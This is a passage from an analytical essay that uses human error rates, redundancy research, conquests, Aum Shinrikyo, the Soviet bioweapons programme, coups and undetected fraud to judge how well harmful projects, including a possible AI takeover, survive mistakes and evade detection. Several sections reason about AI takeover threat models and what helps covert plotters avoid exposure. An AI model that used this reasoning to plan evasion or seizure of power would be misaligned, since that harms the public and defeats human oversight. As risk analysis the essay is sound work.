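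*The NOTECHS+* (Ceschi, Costantini and colleagues, 2019) summarises a study by Thomas that used similar methods at one South-East Asian airline. Observers found 508 errors in 323 observations. The crews failed to notice almost half of them and managed fewer than a quarter effectively. They made about half as many errors per observation as crews in the larger set, but failed to notice about the same share.

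Neither study gives a slip rate, because nobody counted the actions that the crews got right. Three errors in 100 actions would be a rate of 3%, well within Panko's range, while three in 1,000 would be 0.3%.

### One fatal error in ten billion

The LessWrong post *Humans are very reliable agents* estimates human error rates from road deaths and plane crashes. The US has about one road death per 100 million miles of driving. The post assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, which gives one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. A similar calculation for airlines assumes that the pilot has 100 chances per flight to crash the plane, and gives one crash per billion chances.

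The death rate is still about right. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, put it at 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026) and 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026 (*Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026). The weak point is the figure of 100 decisions per mile because, as a commenter objected, few of those decisions are matters of life and death. If a driver faces one such decision per mile, the fatal error rate is one in 100 million, and if it is one every 100 miles, the rate is one in a million. An error rate of one in a million would still be impressive, but it is 10,000 times worse than the post's figure.

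Driving makes correction unusually easy. Science Serving Society, a website on traffic safety, describes it as a closed loop, in which the driver turns the wheel a little, sees what happens and turns it again. Throwing a ball is an open loop, because the thrower can't adjust the throw after letting go. A driver who drifts left for a second has made an error and fixed it before it causes harm. Sending an email or firing a missile is closer to an open loop.

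Drivers make many errors. A library record of the American Automobile Association's *A report of driving errors made by 10,860 licensed drivers* (1965) gives a total of 143,695, or one every 0.4 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year makes 25,000 errors a year. Science Serving Society estimates that the average American driver crashes about once in 11.7 years, or about once in 170,000 miles at its assumed yearly mileage. Combined with the 2025 death rate, these figures imply roughly 425,000 errors for each crash and 230 million for each death. The comparison is crude, since the error count is 60 years old and depends on what the observers chose to call an error, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion that very few errors lead to crashes.

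A driving error may not kill anyone because the driver corrects the steering, another driver brakes, or the lane has room to spare. The Highway Safety Manual's *Human Factors* (2009) cites a study of urban intersections that found about 2,000 near misses for every crash. It attributes the gap between errors and crashes to drivers compensating for one another's mistakes and to forgiving circumstances.

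### Person or surroundings

Commenters on the post doubted that this reliability came from the driver alone, which leaves open how reliable people would be in a less forgiving environment. One said that a joystick allows finer control than a steering wheel, but that people who tested joysticks in cars crashed more because it was too easy to jerk the stick by accident. Car makers kept the wheel, so part of drivers' reliability comes from its tolerance for clumsy movements. Another commenter noted that human error caused disasters in early space flight and nuclear power, and that people then changed the work so that the same errors did less damage.

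In a discussion called *Reliability is way more important than people realized*, one participant argued that people have shaped jobs so that mistakes are less often fatal, and that people detect and correct errors better than AI systems do. Another found the second explanation more plausible, since humans seem able to become reliable at almost anything. The first replied that unaided people could not do many of these jobs safely 150 or 200 years ago.

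Comparing software with spreadsheets roughly separates how often people err from how often they catch it. Programmers and spreadsheet developers make errors at about the same rate. Professional software teams then inspect and test their code in several rounds, which reduces errors from 2–5% of lines to 0.1–0.3%. This takes 25% to 40% of their development time, according to Panko. Spreadsheet developers seldom do anything comparable. When auditors and other inspectors spent days on each of 85 working spreadsheets, they found errors in 94% of them. The studies that gave a rate found errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells, not far below the rate in laboratory studies.

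Procedure therefore accounts for most of the difference between 2% and 0.2%. Much of it would work as well on an AI agent's code as on a person's, since a test that runs a program and checks the result works the same way whoever wrote it. An agent that matched a programmer's error rate but worked without tests would leave about ten times as many errors behind.

Road deaths show a similar pattern. When the American Automobile Association counted its drivers' errors, the US death rate per mile was roughly five times what it is now. Some of the fall is because fewer people drive drunk, but seat belts, airbags, better roads and faster medical care also contributed a great deal without requiring drivers to make fewer errors.

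Reliability still depends partly on the person. A commenter on *Humans are very reliable agents* pointed out that the road-death figure includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and that an alert driver does much better on the same roads. Surroundings can't explain that difference, or why a driver slows down in fog that no road engineer planned for. People seem to make the fast corrections and to be generally cautious, while their surroundings leave room for error and catch many of the mistakes people miss. The studies don't show how much each contributes, and the balance surely differs between a motorway and an operating theatre.

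If every uncorrected error were fatal, a project would need an uncorrected error rate of at most 0.07% to have an even chance of finishing 1,000 steps. Tested software doesn't meet that standard. Professional teams leave errors in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines, so a program with a million lines would contain between 1,000 and 3,000 errors. Such programs still run banks and telephone networks, because most of the errors are in features that few people use or cause only minor problems. If a harmful project resembles a large program in this respect, it can survive many mistakes. If it depends on a few decisive acts, the average error rate is a poor guide to its chances, which depend more on how often people get those acts wrong under pressure.

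### Do backups make organisations safer?

Redundancy means having a second person or device do a job, or check it, in case the first one fails. Inspectors, co-pilots and spare parts are all examples. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether redundancy can make a dangerous organisation safe.

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of Berkeley thought that some organisations came remarkably close to operating without errors. They called them high-reliability organisations and studied air traffic control, a power company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Their 1987 article on the carriers described a flight deck where young sailors, many of them new to the ship, launched and landed jets at short intervals with very few serious accidents. Many people listened to the same radio traffic and spoke up if something sounded wrong. Even the most junior sailor on deck had the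 authority, and the duty, to stop flight operations if they saw a danger. The Navy replaced a large part of the crew every year, so the reliability can't have come mainly from experienced individuals.

The sociologist Charles Perrow had taken a much darker view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however careful the staff, because the parts interact in ways nobody foresees and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Backups can make things worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. One of his cases was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, whose designers added pieces of zirconium late in the design as a safety measure. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

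Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Like the Navy's carriers, the nuclear forces had looked good up close, with no accidental nuclear detonation or launch, but Sagan found a long series of close calls in the archives. In 1968 a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. It was there as a backup to watch the base's radar station, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. Sagan argued that if one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, headquarters might have mistaken the loss of the station for the start of a war, which was the kind of false alarm the bomber was meant to prevent.

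In a later article on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire. A single cause may disable both the main system and its backup. People may relax because they assume someone else is checking. An organisation may also feel safer and take greater risks, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. Adding guards also raises the chance that one of them is disloyal and might steal. If one guard in 1,000 is disloyal, the chance of having at least one is 0.5% in a force of five and nearly 5% in a force of 50.

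Backups can also hide faults, since a system with a working spare runs as normal when one part breaks. Suppose a pump and its spare each fail 1% of the time, independently. The chance that both are down at once is one in 10,000. But if nobody tests the spare, and it sits broken and unnoticed for half the year, the chance that neither works rises to about one in 200.

Each side has good evidence for a narrower claim than the one it is known for. The Berkeley researchers saw people catch errors all day long, but a few years of observation is too short to measure how often a carrier suffers a once-in-a-century disaster. Sagan found that serious faults survived in an organisation with many backups, but he could not show that fewer backups would have been safer. The backups may be part of the reason that none of the close calls he studied ended in a nuclear explosion. Panko's results with inspection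 teams suggest a middle position for everyday errors. Three checkers are clearly better than one, but not as good as they would be if they worked independently and their misses were unrelated. For rare disasters in complicated systems, there are too few cases to settle the matter.

The two sides agree more than they seem to about what makes backups work. People have to be willing to report errors, and someone has to act on the reports. Sagan thought that large organisations often fail at this, because people who fear blame hide their mistakes and leaders prefer flattering accounts of close calls. The cockpit audits are meant to avoid this problem by removing the blame. Klinect and colleagues knew of no case in which an airline had disciplined a pilot over anything seen in more than 2,200 audited flights. After Continental Airlines' audit in 1996, the company trained all its pilots in managing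 errors, and its next audit in 2000 found 70% fewer approaches outside the limits. That sort of improvement depends on people admitting what they did, though the figure comes from one of the airline's own managers and there is no other airline for comparison.

People working on a secret and harmful project can't invite an outsider to watch them and take notes, and they also have trouble inspecting their own work. A code inspection begins with a meeting where the whole team learns what each part of the program is for, because people who don't understand the purpose of a thing can't tell when it is wrong. Plotters usually tell each helper as little as possible. This lowers the risk of exposure, but it means that only the one or two people who made the overall plan can check it for errors. People are worst at finding errors of this kind, even in good conditions.

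## Conquests and weapons programmes run by people who made serious mistakes

Some of the most destructive projects in history succeeded despite badly flawed plans. The usual examples are the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men made repeated mistakes and still came to rule millions of people.

Kokotajlo's essay on these conquests lists four handicaps that did not stop the conquerors. They had a minuscule share of the world's resources, their weapons and cunning were only somewhat better than their opponents', they knew very little about the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves. The essay is not about error rates, but the last two handicaps are relevant here because ignorance and infighting tend to cause mistakes.

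Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the invaders' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had trained them with his weapons and left, even though they knew the country far better. He credits the rest to strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had practised elsewhere and the locals had not. He calls this a non-expert guess. Historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) gives it some support by showing that many of Cortés's famous moves were standard practice among Spaniards who had already spent a generation conquering the Caribbean.

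### Cortés loses the capital

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, in defiance of Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba. He meant to conquer the Aztec empire. By the end of the year he was living in its island capital, Tenochtitlan, and giving orders through the emperor, Moctezuma, whom he held hostage.

In 1520 Velázquez sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who marched to the coast, attacked Narváez at night and took over his army. But Cortés had left a lieutenant, Pedro de Alvarado, in charge of the capital, and Alvarado's soldiers massacred unarmed nobles at a religious festival. The city rose against them. Cortés then made things worse by leading his enlarged army back into the city, where the Aztecs trapped it.

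The Spaniards tried to escape on the night of 30 June. The Aztecs had cut the causeway to the mainland in several places, and the Spaniards had built one portable bridge to carry from gap to gap. It jammed at the first gap. Cortés told the king that he had lost 150 Spaniards and more than 2,000 native allies. Bernal Díaz, a soldier who was there, put the Spanish dead at more than 800 over five days. The survivors had also lost their cannon and most of their horses and gold.

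The Spaniards escaped to Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. Aztec envoys offered the Tlaxcalans peace if they turned on the Spaniards, and at least one leading commander wanted to accept, but the council refused. If it had accepted, the massacre at the festival would probably have been a fatal error.

Cortés then received men, horses and powder from ships that reached the coast, some of which Velázquez had sent to supply Narváez, believing that Narváez had won. Cortés had thirteen boats built to control the lake around the city, partly with ironwork and rigging from the ships he had destroyed on arrival so that his men couldn't retreat. Smallpox, which had come over with the Spaniards, killed Moctezuma's successor less than three months into his reign.

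During the final siege in 1521, Cortés made another serious mistake. His men advanced into the city without properly filling a gap in the causeway behind them, and the Aztecs counter-attacked, captured dozens of Spaniards and sacrificed them. They nearly captured Cortés too. Many of his allies went home, but most returned when the Aztecs failed to follow up their victory, and the city fell in August.

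Cortés seldom noticed his errors in time to undo them. He recovered because he still had an ally outside the city, a port where ships could land, and an enemy that many of its neighbours hated. These advantages gave him room for error, and an attacker without them, human or artificial, might not have survived the first of these mistakes.

### Pizarro's first two voyages

Spaniards in Panama had heard of a rich kingdom to the south, and Francisco Pizarro wanted to find and conquer it. John Hemming's *The Conquest of the Incas* (1970), long the standard history, describes how badly he began. His first voyage, in 1524, got no further than the coast of what is now Colombia. Hunger and fighting killed many of his men, and his partner Diego de Almagro lost an eye.

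The second voyage left in 1526 and stalled on an island off the same coast. The men were starving, and chroniclers say they smuggled a complaint to the governor of Panama inside a ball of cotton. The governor sent ships to bring everyone home, and all but thirteen of the men chose to leave. Pizarro and the thirteen waited months for a ship to return, then sailed far enough to see an Inca city.

Pizarro's own men had exposed him, but the governor wanted to save lives and had no wish to protect the Incas. Pizarro bypassed the governor by going to Spain and returned with a royal licence.

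Pizarro reached the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, in November 1532 with 168 men, ambushed him, killed much of his retinue and took him hostage. The Spaniards later took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a revolt. Kokotajlo says the rebels wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and supporters of Almagro's son murdered Pizarro in 1541. Spain did not complete its conquest until 1572.

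Pizarro lost men and money in his early failures, but they did little to warn the Incas, and he learned something from each one. On the second voyage, one of his pilots captured a trading raft loaded with gold, silver and fine cloth, good evidence that the kingdom existed. The delay may also have helped him. An epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the later 1520s, and two of his sons then fought a civil war that had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. If he had landed in force in 1527, he might have met a united empire.

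### Disease, allies and luck

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay, including Matthew Barnett, objected that he had left out disease, which they considered the main cause of the Spanish victories. He accepted part of this and added the words "in times of chaos and disruption, at least" to his conclusion. Later he read three long history books on the subject, withdrew the concession and said his original claims were correct. He does not name the books or say what in them changed his mind, so the retraction carries less weight than the argument itself.

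That argument rests partly on his estimate that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. If disease had removed nine tenths of the defenders, they would still have outnumbered him a hundred to one, so disease would leave much of his victory unexplained. But a state that loses its ruler, its commanders and the people who bring in the harvest may keep much less than a tenth of its strength. On the other hand, Mexico's population fell over about a century, with much of the loss coming after 1521, and the Aztecs had enough fighters left to hold out through a siege of nearly three months.

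The Spaniards' allies pose a harder problem for the claim that a small group conquered an empire. Kokotajlo's figures for the final assault are about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spaniards made up about 1% of the army at most. Restall and other historians describe the war as partly a revolt of subject and rival cities, in which the Spaniards were one party and ended up dominant. Kokotajlo can answer that winning those allies was the cunning he had in mind. He also infers from the alliances that an AI takeover need not set humans against machines. One human faction with AI advisers might defeat the others, and the advisers might end up in charge.

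The allies also fed the Spaniards, hid them, carried their boats over the mountains in pieces and replaced their losses. A force of 1,000 that can draw on 100,000 helpers can survive far more mistakes than the same force alone. So the conquest of Mexico is evidence about what a small group can survive if it can get others to work for it, but poor evidence about what it can survive by itself.

Kokotajlo's third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, is meant to answer the objection about disease. Albuquerque set out to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without help from plague or civil war. The plan succeeded only in part, though Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed it by 1513. Roger Crowley's history *Conquerors* (2015) describes how Albuquerque attacked Aden, the port that guards the Red Sea, that year and failed when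 his scaling ladders broke under the weight of his men. He never took the city. His career is still a good example of recovery from error, since he lost Goa within months of first capturing it in 1510 and retook it later that year.

Nobody can rerun these campaigns to see how much of their success was luck. Cortés needed the council of Tlaxcala to vote his way and his enemy's supply ships to arrive. He had only limited influence on the vote and no control over the ships. Both he and Pizarro faced empires with a single ruler they could seize, and many people in those empires wanted that ruler gone.

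### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far fewer advantages and failed much more often, but it still killed people. The fullest account of its weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), for which Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former leaders of the cult in prison.

Shoko Asahara, the founder of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, ran a yoga studio in Tokyo in the 1980s and came to predict an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara then decided to bring about the apocalypse himself, starting with biological weapons. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 followers in Japan and could spend millions of dollars on weapons.

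The biological programme failed at every attempt. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult tested what it believed to be a deadly toxin on mice, and the mice stayed healthy. A member fell into a tank of it, nearly drowned and showed no other ill effects. The cult sprayed it around Tokyo anyway, near American naval bases, an airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. A second effort in 1993 produced such a foul smell that the neighbours complained. The police took samples but did not test them until after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway two years later.

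Some of this was ordinary incompetence, and some came from the way the cult was organised. Asahara's senior followers ran the projects themselves and often exaggerated their progress to please him, as Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports from Danzig's study. The test on the mice should have stopped or at least delayed the first attack, but either nobody wanted to tell Asahara what it meant or he didn't listen.

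The chemical programme had failures too, but it eventually produced a nerve agent that worked. In June 1994 the cult released it in the city of Matsumoto to kill judges who were hearing a case against it. The wind shifted and the judges survived, but eight people living nearby died. The police focused on an innocent neighbour, whose wife was among the victims, and the cult remained free for another nine months. It came close to exposure on 1 January 1995, when a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of the agent near one of its compounds. The cult got rid of most of its stock, but that March it hurriedly made more and attacked the subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000.

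The cult had achieved one of its goals, killing many people with an unconventional weapon, but it never came close to bringing on an apocalypse. The police raided its compounds two days after the attack and arrested Asahara in May. Japan executed him and twelve of his followers in 2018.

Danzig and colleagues attribute the cult's success largely to persistence. The cult needed time for trial and error, and got it because nobody stopped it. They call the police pursuit "remarkably lax", but also found that the little the police did was very disruptive. In 1990, for example, officers arrested three leaders for land fraud, without knowing that the cult planned to build a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult took the arrests as the start of a larger raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. In terms of the exposure formula, the chance that a failure led to discovery was very low for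 most of the cult's history. Its leaders feared discovery much more than they needed to, and that fear delayed their weapons programme.

William Rosenau, an American terrorism researcher, drew the opposite lesson in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001). He pointed out that the cult had money, trained people and strong motivation, yet failed completely to make a biological weapon that could kill on a large scale. He concluded that making one must be much harder than many experts had claimed. He also thought that cults may be especially bad at it, because paranoia and fantasy are hard to combine with careful science.

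The two readings mostly concern different programmes. Danzig's team agrees that biological weapons are harder, and offered a rule of thumb, quoted in Fox News' *Study*, that makers of ordinary bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. The main disagreement is over how reassuring the failures are. Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which a group can fire several blanks before it reaches a loaded chamber. That comparison works only if the attempts differ, because a group that lacks the same knowledge every time will keep failing. Bleek thinks the biological programme faced several further obstacles beyond the one that stopped it, so fixing a single mistake would not have been enough.

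Aum benefited from giving up, at least for a while, on a method that kept failing and putting its effort into one that suited its skills better. Its biological attacks failed so quietly that they brought little risk of arrest, but the cult also learned very little from them about what had gone wrong. An attacker that can test its work in private, and believes the results, would learn more from each failure than Aum did.

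### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Soviet Union was one of the first countries to sign the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, and then it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. From about 1973, Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines, carried out much of the work. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, is the most detailed history and describes a network of military and civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people.

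The worst known mistake happened in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of more than a million people. Anthrax escaped from a military plant and drifted over a residential and industrial district, killing at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior Biopreparat official, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that one shift had removed a clogged filter and failed to record it in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without one. He heard this story from others, and historians aren't sure it is right. If it is, the lapse was much like the skipped cockpit callouts in airline audits.

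A leak like that would have ended most secret projects. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, still kept some tissue samples and notes, but they couldn't publish what they knew while the Soviet state lasted. The American government publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but Soviet officials kept to the meat story. In 1988 they presented it to scientists in the United States, some of whom found it plausible.

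The military shifted production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, and Biopreparat kept expanding through the 1980s. The decisive leak came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Even then, the American and British governments pressed Moscow mostly in private, and some of the work continued. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused it. Two years later, a study in *Science* by Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the Sverdlovsk plant.

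The programme stayed largely hidden for most of two decades, including ten years after an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city. The state's power over its own territory made this possible. In Sverdlovsk the police, courts, newspapers and hospitals all answered to the government that ran the programme. A private group that had killed 66 of its neighbours would have faced all of these institutions. Aum survived for nine months after its attack in Matsumoto because of a mistaken investigation, which is much weaker protection than controlling the investigators.

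The state also protected the programme from foreigners. Western governments suspected a great deal but had no way to close a laboratory in the Urals. The treaty had no inspectors, outsiders could not travel freely to the sites, and those governments did not want to risk their other dealings with Moscow.

Money and time also helped. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that secrecy slows such programmes because it separates specialists who need to learn from one another. The Soviet Union could compensate by employing more people for longer, but a lone actor who works in secret faces the same problem without the staff to make up for it.

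The Soviet programme had the protection of a state, which an AI agent would have only if a state, or someone nearly as powerful, gave it. The programme is therefore more like a government using AI for harm than an AI acting alone. It also never carried out a planned mass killing. It built weapons and hid them, but the people it is known to have killed were mostly Soviet citizens who died by accident. This is good evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret even after a terrible mistake, but it doesn't show whether the weapons would have worked in a war.

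### Narváez in Florida

All these projects are famous because they achieved something, so they may be unrepresentative. Kokotajlo anticipated this objection and gave three answers. First, three men from the same small region conquered large territories within a few years of one another, which would be a strange coincidence if they had succeeded by luck alone. Second, he hadn't heard of Albuquerque when he started the essay, but predicted from the first two cases that there would be a third, and then found him. Third, he did not think these were a few successes among many failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell.

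He deserves credit for the prediction, but he predicted that he would find another success, and he did not look for failures, of which there were many. One was the expedition of Pánfilo de Narváez, who had lost an eye when Cortés defeated him and took over his army. Narváez later got a royal licence to conquer Florida and landed near Tampa Bay in April 1528 with about 400 men. According to Andrés Reséndez's history *A Land So Strange* (2007), he didn't know where he was. He sent his ships along the coast to look for a harbour and marched inland with 300 men. Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, the expedition's treasurer, later wrote that he had argued against leaving the ships, though he had a strong motive to say so. The ships never found the army again.

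Narváez had heard of a rich country called Apalachee. When he reached it he found maize but no gold, and he took a local chief hostage. The same tactic gave Cortés and Pizarro control of empires, at least for a time, but in Apalachee it angered the people, and they attacked. No rival city offered shelter, and no reinforcements came. The Spaniards ate their horses, built five crude boats and tried to follow the coast to Mexico. Storms and currents scattered the boats, and Narváez drifted out to sea and disappeared. Of the 300 who had marched inland, only Cabeza de Vaca and three companions reached Mexico, eight years after the landing.

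Narváez had roughly as many men as Cortés had started with, had similar weapons, and knew about as little of the country. He was probably a worse commander, but more successful conquistadors also failed in similar conditions. Hernando de Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains at the capture of Atahualpa, took more than 600 men to Florida in 1539 and did little better. He died by the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men survived. Cortés himself led a march to Honduras in 1524 to punish a rebellious officer and lost much of his company to hunger and disease. The officer was already dead when he arrived. Men who had succeeded in Mexico and Peru failed when they had no resentful subjects to recruit and no emperor to seize.

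That weakens Kokotajlo's third answer. Both great empires fell, but an AI that attempted a takeover might be in the position of Narváez rather than Cortés, and it might not find out which until it was too late to turn back. His claim that small forces *occasionally* conquer large territories still holds. The cases also refute the claim that a project with serious errors cannot succeed, since a single counterexample is enough to disprove it.

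Success stories don't show how often people recover from serious mistakes. Suppose that 200 expeditions each make one disastrous mistake. If half of them recover, historians have 100 success stories. If only 2% recover, historians still have four, and Kokotajlo used three. A reader who knows only the success stories can't tell which recovery rate is correct, but errors would provide much more protection if the rate were 2%.

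Failures also leave fewer records. Much of what historians know about Narváez's march comes from Cabeza de Vaca, and if his boat had been lost at sea like Narváez's, the archives would hold only a line or two about the expedition. A collection of famous conquests therefore makes disaster look easier to survive than it was. Secret weapons programmes can create the opposite bias, because the best-hidden ones are missing from the histories. The Soviet programme is on the list only because people inside it talked and the state that protected it collapsed, so a collection of known programmes may make secrecy look harder to keep than it is.

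## How often frauds and coups succeed

Nobody has a full list of the expeditions that ended like Narváez's. Coups are easier to count because failed attempts usually make the news. Failed frauds end up in court, but researchers have to estimate the number of successful ones because those stay hidden.

### About half of coup attempts succeed

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne keep one of the most widely used lists of coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. A later count gives 245 successes in 491 attempts (49.9%). Powell and Thyne last updated the list on 29 August 2026 and warn that they will soon revise the data substantially.

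They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state's elite to remove the head of government. They count it as a success if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days, even if the junta falls in its second week.

The word "overt" excludes plots that the authorities stopped before anyone acted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a register at the University of Illinois, includes some of these. Its version for 1945 to 2023 lists 443 successful coups and 352 failed attempts, a success rate of 56%. It also lists 205 conspiracies, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 44%. A more recent version lists 472 successes and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%.

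Even 44% is probably too high for plots in general, since many must have failed early without anyone recording them. The plotters who do act are mostly officers and politicians with troops or offices of their own, and they choose a moment when they think they can win. Outsiders who tried the same thing would presumably succeed much less often.

Still, coup plotters are error-prone and usually get only one try. If they made an irreparable error in 1% of their actions, a 50% success rate would mean that a coup has only about 69 actions in which such an error is fatal. The true number would be lower, because some coups fail when loyal troops resist rather than through the plotters' mistakes. So either coups involve few actions that can ruin them, or most of the mistakes plotters make do little harm.

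### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many frauds go undetected. The share of companies caught committing fraud equals the share that commit it multiplied by the chance that a fraud is detected. Only the share caught can be observed, so to estimate the chance of detection, the researchers needed a group of companies in which almost every fraud came to light.

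The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen provided one. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the books carefully. Journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds.

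Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny could not have deterred these frauds because they had started before it.

Suppose a certain kind of fraud came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If both groups had committed it at the same rate, and every fraud at the former clients came out, then another 2% of the other companies must have had frauds that stayed hidden. A fraud at one of those other companies would have had a one in three chance of being detected.

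The best estimate was that 33% of frauds came to light, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. It was based on restated accounts and frauds that auditors uncovered, since new auditors were best placed to find those. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing securities fraud, whether or not it was discovered, with a 95% interval from 7% to 14%.

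The answer depends heavily on what counts as fraud. The last column uses the 33% estimate throughout.

| Measure of misconduct | Estimated chance of detection | Companies doing it in an average year |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud uncovered by auditors | 29% | 2.5% |
| Enforcement action by the market regulator | 52% | 8% |
| Securities fraud lawsuit | 47% | 10% |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% | 41% |

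Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse than other companies on any of the eight measures of fraud that the researchers checked for 1998 to 2000. This supports the assumption that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, which might seem the most doubtful assumption because Enron was one of them. The groups also did not differ significantly in 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, though there were too few lawsuits in those years to rule out a difference.

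The other assumption, that every fraud at the former clients came out, is almost certainly false. If some escaped detection, the normal chance of detection is below 33% and fraud is more common than estimated. The data are also limited because auditors uncovered only 21 of the frauds in the comparison, the companies settled the lawsuits without a court deciding whether anyone meant to deceive, and auditing has changed a lot since 2005.

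About two thirds of frauds go undetected, but an undetected fraud doesn't always succeed. Dyck and colleagues describe how the Japanese company Olympus made itself poorer by hiding a $730 million loss for 20 years, partly through bad acquisitions that cost $300 million.

### Samples of caught fraudsters

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, is the largest regular survey of fraud at work. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. In the 2024 edition, the typical fraud lasted 12 months before someone found it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees.

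Data like these cannot give a success rate, because every fraud in the sample was caught. The survey would look the same whether its 2,402 cases came from about 7,200 frauds, with one in three caught, or from about 48,000, with one in twenty caught. The 12-month figure also leaves out any fraud that has gone unnoticed for 20 years.

The survey does show how colleagues hinder a fraudster. ACFE lists refusing to take holidays among the warning signs associated with the largest losses, at a median of $250,000. Someone who steals from the accounts has good reason to stay at work, because whoever fills in for them might look at the books.

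### Sixteen years of warnings about Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker and former chairman of the Nasdaq exchange, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones. He claimed to buy shares in large companies and limit losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price, but he didn't make the trades.

His story had obvious problems. His returns were remarkably steady and had shown no relation to the stock market in over ten years, and nobody could reproduce them with the same strategy. Trading volume on the options exchanges was too low to include the trades he described, and nobody could find the firms on the other side of them. Several private investors noticed these problems and didn't invest with him, even though they had no power to demand documents.

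The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, did have that power. Its inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why it had missed the fraud. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and two sceptical press articles in 2001. The analyst Harry Markopolos sent versions of one complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and gave about 30 reasons for thinking so. Other warnings came from a hedge fund manager, an anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million, and someone who wrote that Madoff kept two sets of records.

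The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations. To expose the fraud, its staff only had to ask an independent party whether the trades existed, and they came close several times:

- In 1992 they looked at records from the depository that handles share trades, but they got the records from Madoff.
- In an examination that began in 2004, they drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data. They never sent it because they thought the reply would take too long to review.
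- In a parallel examination, an official asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff said had gone through it. It replied that there had been no activity in the account, and the official did nothing further.
- In the investigation of Markopolos's 2005 complaint, staff learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about. They didn't pursue that either.

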